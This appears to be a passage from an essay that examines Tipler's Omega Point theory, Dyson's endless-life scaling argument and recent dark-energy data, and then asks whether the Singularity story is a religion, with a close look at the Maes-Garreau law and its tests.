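In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were dimmer than expected, which meant that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The unknown cause is called *dark energy*. If the acceleration continues, the universe will never collapse. Tipler accepts that his theory would then be false, and proposes that our descendants will stop the acceleration.

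Tipler's explanation relies on the Higgs field, which fills space and gives particles their mass. He suggests that the excess of matter over antimatter keeps this field slightly above its lowest energy, and that this excess energy accelerates the universe's expansion. Burning hydrogen in a star releases only 0.7 percent of its mass as energy. Future civilisations could release all of matter's mass as energy by reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. As they used up the matter for fuel, the Higgs field would relax, the acceleration would stop and the universe would collapse.

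Nobody knows how to reverse that process on a useful scale, and Tipler doesn't calculate whether the leftover energy would match the observed acceleration. By his own figures, the energy density of the Higgs field is about 10^55 times that of dark energy, so the two large contributions would have to cancel almost perfectly. The acceleration also means that travellers from Earth can only reach galaxies within about ten billion light years, by his estimate, but matter has to be destroyed throughout the universe. Tipler concludes that other civilisations must exist beyond that distance, roughly one in each region of that size, and that all of them will burn their matter too, but his only reason for expecting them is that the theory requires them.

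Tipler suggests two tests. A telescope a million kilometres across might find oxygen in the atmospheres of planets ten billion light years away. A cheaper experiment would check whether the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang passes through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat radiation does. A positive result would be a remarkable discovery, but would support his account of the early universe more directly than his forecast of the universe's end.

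Tipler has not given up on the Omega Point. *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024) describes such work as "scientific theology" and shows him at a recent Oxford Union debate.

### Would a recollapse save the theory?

Recent measurements have made a collapse somewhat less far-fetched. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the positions of millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other data, these results fit weakening dark energy better than constant dark energy. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Later in 2025, the group behind one of those sets recalibrated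 its data, and the 4.2 figure fell to 3.2.

Junhyuk Son, Young-Wook Lee and colleagues went further in November 2025, arguing that exploding stars from younger populations are fainter, and that correcting for this shows the universe's expansion is already slowing down. Other astronomers dispute the size of the correction.

If dark energy faded to nothing, a universe as nearly flat as ours could go on expanding for ever, though more slowly. A collapse requires something more, such as negative energy in empty space. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model of this kind to the new data. In their best fit, the expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends about 9 billion years later. Models without a collapse also fit the data.

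If Luu and colleagues are right, one of Tipler's premises would hold, but their model would make the others harder to satisfy. Measurements show that space is so close to flat that, if the universe is closed, its far side must now be at least several hundred billion light years away. A signal leaving Earth today could travel only to places now within a few tens of billions of light years before the universe ended, so life from Earth could not spread through the universe in time to steer it.

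The collapse might also take the wrong form. The new models usually describe dark energy as a *scalar field*, which has a strength but no direction at each point in space. In 1973 Vladimir Belinskii and Isaak Khalatnikov showed that such a field can end the back-and-forth changes of shape in a collapsing universe. The universe then shrinks in all directions at once and horizons form. Life would have to overcome this as well, and would still need computers that work below the Planck time.

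### Deutsch changes his mind

The best-known defence of Tipler's physics is the last chapter of Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality*. Tipler posted much of it on his website, with his replies inserted, as *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT* (Deutsch, 1997). Deutsch starts from what he calls the Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a computer that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps. An Omega Point seemed to be the only kind of future that provides both, so he concluded that our universe must have one.

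He also explains why people would keep steering the universe in its last second. Someone with one second to live might not bother, but people near the Omega Point would have "all the time in the world" in front of them and, subjectively, would always be at the beginning of their lives. Deutsch thought the theory should be the standard account of the future until an experiment refuted it, and he blamed Tipler's exaggerated religious claims for its poor reputation.

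His argument is weakest where it moves from a principle about computers to the shape of the universe. Our evidence for the Turing principle comes from computers that take finitely many steps. Deutsch replied that science always goes beyond its evidence, and that a principle that holds only approximately would explain nothing. But a principle can hold for every finite calculation, however long, even if no one can perform an infinite one.

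In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch wrote that observation had ruled out the Omega Point, because the universe's expansion was accelerating. But he thought unlimited computation might still be possible if people could learn to use dark energy as fuel, which they might collect over greater and greater distances. Their computers would have to run more and more slowly, but the people inside them wouldn't notice, and the number of computational steps could still grow without limit.

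### Thinking ever more slowly

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had worked out much earlier how life could have endless experience by slowing down. In *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979), he considered a universe that expands and cools forever. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so life can save energy by cooling down. Dyson assumed that a creature at half the temperature lives half as fast and uses a quarter of the power. Each subjective year then lasts twice as long and uses half as much energy.

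Suppose that the first subjective year takes one calendar year and one unit of energy, and that the creature halves its temperature after each subjective year. Successive subjective years use 1, 1/2, 1/4 units of energy and so on, so two units are enough for endless life. Each subjective year also lasts twice as many calendar years as the one before, so the twentieth takes more than half a million. This is Yudkowsky's series in reverse, with intervals that double instead of halving. The series has no endpoint, so the creature never has to finish infinitely many steps in a finite time.

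A very cold creature can't radiate its waste heat as fast as it produces it, so Dyson proposed that it hibernate, staying awake for a smaller and smaller fraction of the time while continuing to give off heat. In one of his examples, subjective time grows as the fourth root of calendar time, so ten times as much experience takes ten thousand times as long. Dyson concluded that, if his scaling laws were valid, life and communication could continue for ever on a finite store of energy.

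Krauss and the physicist Glenn Starkman argue that they are not. In *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000), they conclude that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information, so conscious life must end. The problem is especially clear in an accelerating universe, which has a horizon that gives off faint radiation. Because of this radiation, nothing can stay colder than about 2 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero without using energy to cool itself, so the energy needed to erase a bit stops falling. At that temperature, one joule can erase about 5 × 10^52 bits, enough to run an upload for 10^29 subjective years. But the expansion also carries most matter out of reach, which leaves a civilisation with a finite supply of energy.

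Without acceleration, the dispute is closer. In quantum mechanics, a system of limited size can have only certain energies, with gaps between them. A mind in such a system stops thinking when it gets too cold to cross the smallest gap. A mind also sometimes needs to erase information. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal describes Dyson's reply that these objections apply to digital life but that analog life might escape them. Dyson's model for analog life was the intelligent cloud of gas in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. The gaps between a cloud's energies shrink as it grows, so a cloud that keeps growing might never get too cold to think. Nobody has shown that such a cloud could think at all, let alone think for ever at a slowing pace.

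Krauss and Starkman allow one exception, for "exotic and uncertain strong gravitational effects", and Tipler's collapse would depend on such effects. But Vidal points out that both Tipler's and Dyson's schemes would fail if the universe's expansion kept accelerating. Dyson's scheme would benefit more than Tipler's if dark energy is fading. If dark energy decayed to zero without becoming negative, the universe would keep expanding and cool without limit, and the only remaining obstacle for Dyson's creatures would be the gaps between their energy levels.

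## Whether the Singularity story is a religious one

Tipler identifies the Omega Point with God and promises the resurrection of the dead, so "religious" is an accurate description of his theory. People who expect a technological singularity usually present it as a forecast about machines, but critics have called it religious too. The Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod called it "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, describes the movement behind the AI boom as a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism.

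Calling the Singularity story religious can mean four things. The story may descend from religious ideas. It may have the structure of a religious apocalypse, with a coming break in history, a saved community and a victory over death. It may serve the social functions of a religion, such as giving people comfort and a purpose. Or people may believe it without evidence. Only the lack of evidence would bear directly on whether anyone should accept the forecasts, and a belief can have the other three features and still be supported by evidence.

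### Descent from Teilhard

Teilhard is the best-documented religious ancestor of the Singularity story. Barrow and Tipler recast his Omega Point as physics in 1986, and the philosopher Eric Steinhart, in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008), traces the idea from them to Moravec and other transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Kurzweil holds a weaker version, in which evolution moves towards "our conception of God" but never reaches it. Steinhart observes that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. Bostrom's detailed 2005 history of the movement mentions Teilhard only once.

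The links are also personal. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. Max More and the other Extropians offered their philosophy as an alternative to religion, but Moravec spoke at their first conference in 1994 and Kurzweil at their fifth in 2001.

Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, connects the Extropians to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei predicts an "age of miracles" without cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He also hopes for "biological freedom", which Torres takes to be a less strange name for the Extropians' "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body radically. Torres concludes that the cures are marketing and that the real goal is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. The two terms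 mean nearly the same thing, but the passage Torres quotes is about letting people choose what to become. It doesn't show that Amodei wants to replace those who choose to stay as they are.

Steinhart himself creates some of the resemblance between Teilhard and Kurzweil. He sorts Teilhard's stages of evolution into Kurzweil's six epochs and replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" because he thinks the original notion is obsolete. He also calls Teilhard almost surely the first to discuss technology accelerating towards a singularity, although Adams had calculated a date for the end of the acceleration by 1909. Teilhard's endpoint also differed from Kurzweil's. Teilhard regarded expansion into space as a dead end and expected humanity, once mature enough, to leave matter behind at a "critical point", which he identified with the parousia, the return of Christ.

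The theologian Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister, rejects the transhumanist reading of Teilhard altogether. In a passage quoted by the P2P Foundation, she writes that he did not want to escape biological limits through technology "but to deepen the whole biological process of life". She may be right about his purpose, but he was more enthusiastic about technology than her description suggests. He welcomed electronic computers for speeding up thought, hoped to control heredity, and wrote that "thought might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself".

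Neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Solomonoff's equations for one use anything from Teilhard. So it is fair to describe the Omega Point, and parts of Moravec's and Kurzweil's work, as descended from religion, but not the argument that AI could speed up AI research.

Even a purely religious origin would not make an idea false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers accepted it after 1965, when they found the radiation that the hot early universe had left behind.

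### The structure of an apocalypse

The most careful structural comparison is *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, which finds four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the popular books of Moravec, Kurzweil and other writers on robots and AI. In both, believers divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated because the bad side seems to be winning, expect a perfect new world soon, and expect new bodies to live in it. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the bad side is the body that forgets, ages and dies. The new world is a universe full of computation, and people enter it as software.

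This fits Moravec's uploads very well, but other versions of the singularity much less well. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, writes that what follows the creation of superhuman minds is as hard for us to imagine as opera is for a flatworm. That is a break in history, but it involves no saved community or victory over death, and it doesn't require infinite progress or an Omega Point. The same is true of the recent forecasts that AI will replace the best human researchers.

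In September 2026 the historian Nils Gilman discussed the comparison with Kevin Kelly in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). Twenty years earlier, Kelly had objected that charts of progress always seem to put the singularity in the present. Kelly, who is a Christian, sees some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". He says people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone, which he finds "kind of silly". He expects things to get slowly and unevenly better, with new problems at every step. He also thinks people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, as with language.

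Kelly's complaint about the missing middle is good, because a forecast that lists only paradise and extinction leaves out most possible futures. His example of language is less convincing. Early speakers could not study what was happening to them, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos knew before Hiroshima that they were about to change war.

Gilman's own explanation comes from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that Marxists and fascists were trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final judgement of history within history and by human effort. Gilman sees the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where a small group of initiates believes it is managing a technical process that will soon bring history to its end, in either abundance or extinction.

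The religious comparison plausibly describes how some executives talk, but it is a poor reason to doubt them, because it also fits the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb that worked. In July 1945 President Truman wrote in his diary that the atomic bomb might be the "fire destruction" prophesied after Noah.

In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the essayist Sam Kahn (2026) likens Elon Musk, who predicts that money won't matter in 2036, to a preacher who says the millennium is coming and asks for donations in the meantime. He also finds religion in Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, which compares the people running a simulation to gods and considers whether they might reward or punish us after death.

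Kahn is right about the parallels, which Bostrom draws himself. But Kahn presents Bostrom's paper as an argument that we are probably simulated. Bostrom argues only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run such simulations, almost none that survives wants to, or we are almost certainly in one. He suggests dividing our belief roughly evenly among them, which would be odd for a creed because it gives only about a third of our belief to the claim that we are simulated.

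### Expecting it and fearing it

Many people who expect superhuman AI are afraid of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent, and Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

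Some people fear that AI will kill everyone. Their fear doesn't by itself distinguish their prediction from a religious apocalypse, since religious apocalypses are also full of terror. But in the Book of Revelation the faithful are saved, whereas an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who predicted it. Their prediction is therefore hard to explain as a wish for immortality.

### What believers get from it

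David Brin's 1998 comment on Vinge's essay places the singularity in a long series of hopes for transcendence. People had mostly sought a higher state through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline, but in the past century or so, Brin writes, some turned to knowledge and skill instead. Marxists and Freudians expected their models of society and the mind to bring general happiness. Others put their faith in eugenics, in nuclear power too cheap to meter, in space colonies, and finally in encrypting every message on the internet. These enthusiasms often came with contempt for an ordinary society that did not always treat clever people kindly.

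Brin's list is a reason for caution, because none of these projects delivered what its enthusiasts promised. But it doesn't show that the next one will fail too, and nuclear power and encryption did work as technologies. Brin thought a singularity very likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us, and that "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". This is a reason to hope for a singularity, not to expect one, and he gives it right after warning about such hopes.

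Some groups openly take on the role of a religion. Giulio Prisco founded the Turing Church, whose members discuss technological resurrection, and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt co-founded Terasem, which calls itself a "transreligion" and hopes to preserve people's minds in software. Both are small. Kurzweil has no church, but his forecast affects how he lives and how he faces death. He has taken large numbers of supplements for years in the hope of living until medicine can keep him alive indefinitely, and he has arranged for a company to freeze his body if he dies before then.

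Geraci also argues that promises of salvation in popular books bring robotics and AI researchers prestige and help them win public support and money. This could explain why the most dramatic versions of the Singularity story spread furthest. A book that promises immortality by 2045 will find more readers than a paper on transistor prices, even if the paper has better evidence.

People inside the movement noticed early the danger of treating the Singularity as a religious idea. Sandberg warned in the 1990s that the idea of transcending humanity fits too well with what minds are ready to believe. He complained that discussions often ended with someone saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, just as some believers end theirs with the will of God. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious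 terms, though his critics may doubt that he follows his own advice.

Religious thinkers disagree about whether to see AI as a rival. Sammons does, while Delio is more hopeful. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Delio, 2026), she argues that the encyclical's answer to AI, which is to remain human, is too small. In August she called alarm about AI "the wrong panic", because she thinks the real crisis is people's loss of inner depth (*Lean Toward What is Being Born*, Delio, 2026). *The Second Fire* (Delio, 2026), an essay from October, starts from Teilhard's principle that "union differentiates", meaning that things which truly unite become more fully themselves. In it, she describes love as the energy that draws the whole cosmos towards Omega, and places AI "between the given and the made".

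Delio's view is an example of an openly religious account of AI. It gives no date or rate of progress, and she says the energy it depends on cannot be measured from outside, so nothing an AI company does next year could refute it.

### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

If people believed in the singularity because they were afraid of dying, they should predict that it will arrive in time to save them. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tested this idea in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She collected public predictions of uploading and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case.

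Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. Kelly revived the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The *Maes-Garreau law* is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and about half fell within the predictors' lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100.

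That is weak support. A forty-year-old who lives to 100 has sixty years left, so any predicted date within those sixty years would count, whatever the reason for it. Maes's version is much stricter, because the date must fall near the end of the forecaster's life.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the demanding version. Of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of those. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen there by chance. In a sample this small, the difference is about three predictions.

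Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence for a different habit, that of putting AI about twenty years away. A third of the expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to matter but too far off to be proved wrong for a while. That figure needs some care, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced their comparison of experts with non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. Their test of lifespans didn't depend on that comparison.

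AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. The pattern was also absent from a 2022 survey of a separate group, AI researchers, in which those with more years in the field gave slightly later dates, if anything.

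These tests concern human-level AI, which doesn't by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for uploading, where the wish to survive would have more influence. Nobody has repeated Maes's test with data that others can check, and individual cases prove little. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity, while Yudkowsky was 41 for most of 2021, the year he had once calculated for it. Tipler promises immortality but puts it billions of years away. He doesn't need an early date because he expects to be resurrected.

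The law is also becoming useless as a test for wishful thinking, because most adults can now expect to live to the predicted dates. The AI Futures Project names 2027. Even the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, when everyone now under 56 will still be under 80. AI Impacts proposes checking instead whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

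### Faith and evidence

Some parts of the singularity story have more evidence than others. METR measured a faster pace of progress at Anthropic, which is evidence that AI is helping to build better AI. There is very little evidence that uploading will follow by 2040, and none that a person could live through endless time before a finite date. Someone who accepts all three claims with the same confidence is treating them as a creed, unlike someone who accepts only the first.

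How people respond when the evidence changes is another sign. Meyer kept McKenna's theory going by moving its end date after 2012 had passed. AI forecasters have also missed dates, and some have moved them. But the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later after criticism and earlier after new evidence. We would expect people who are trying to get a forecast right to change it in both directions and state their reasons, although those reasons may still be bad.

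The religious reading is most useful for explaining why AI, uploading and immortality are so often predicted together, even though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. Christians already had a story in which judgement, a new body and eternal life arrive together, and readers who know it may not notice that AI, uploading and immortality each need a separate argument. But the religious reading cannot establish how long an AI system needs to build its successor, which believers and sceptics alike would have to measure.
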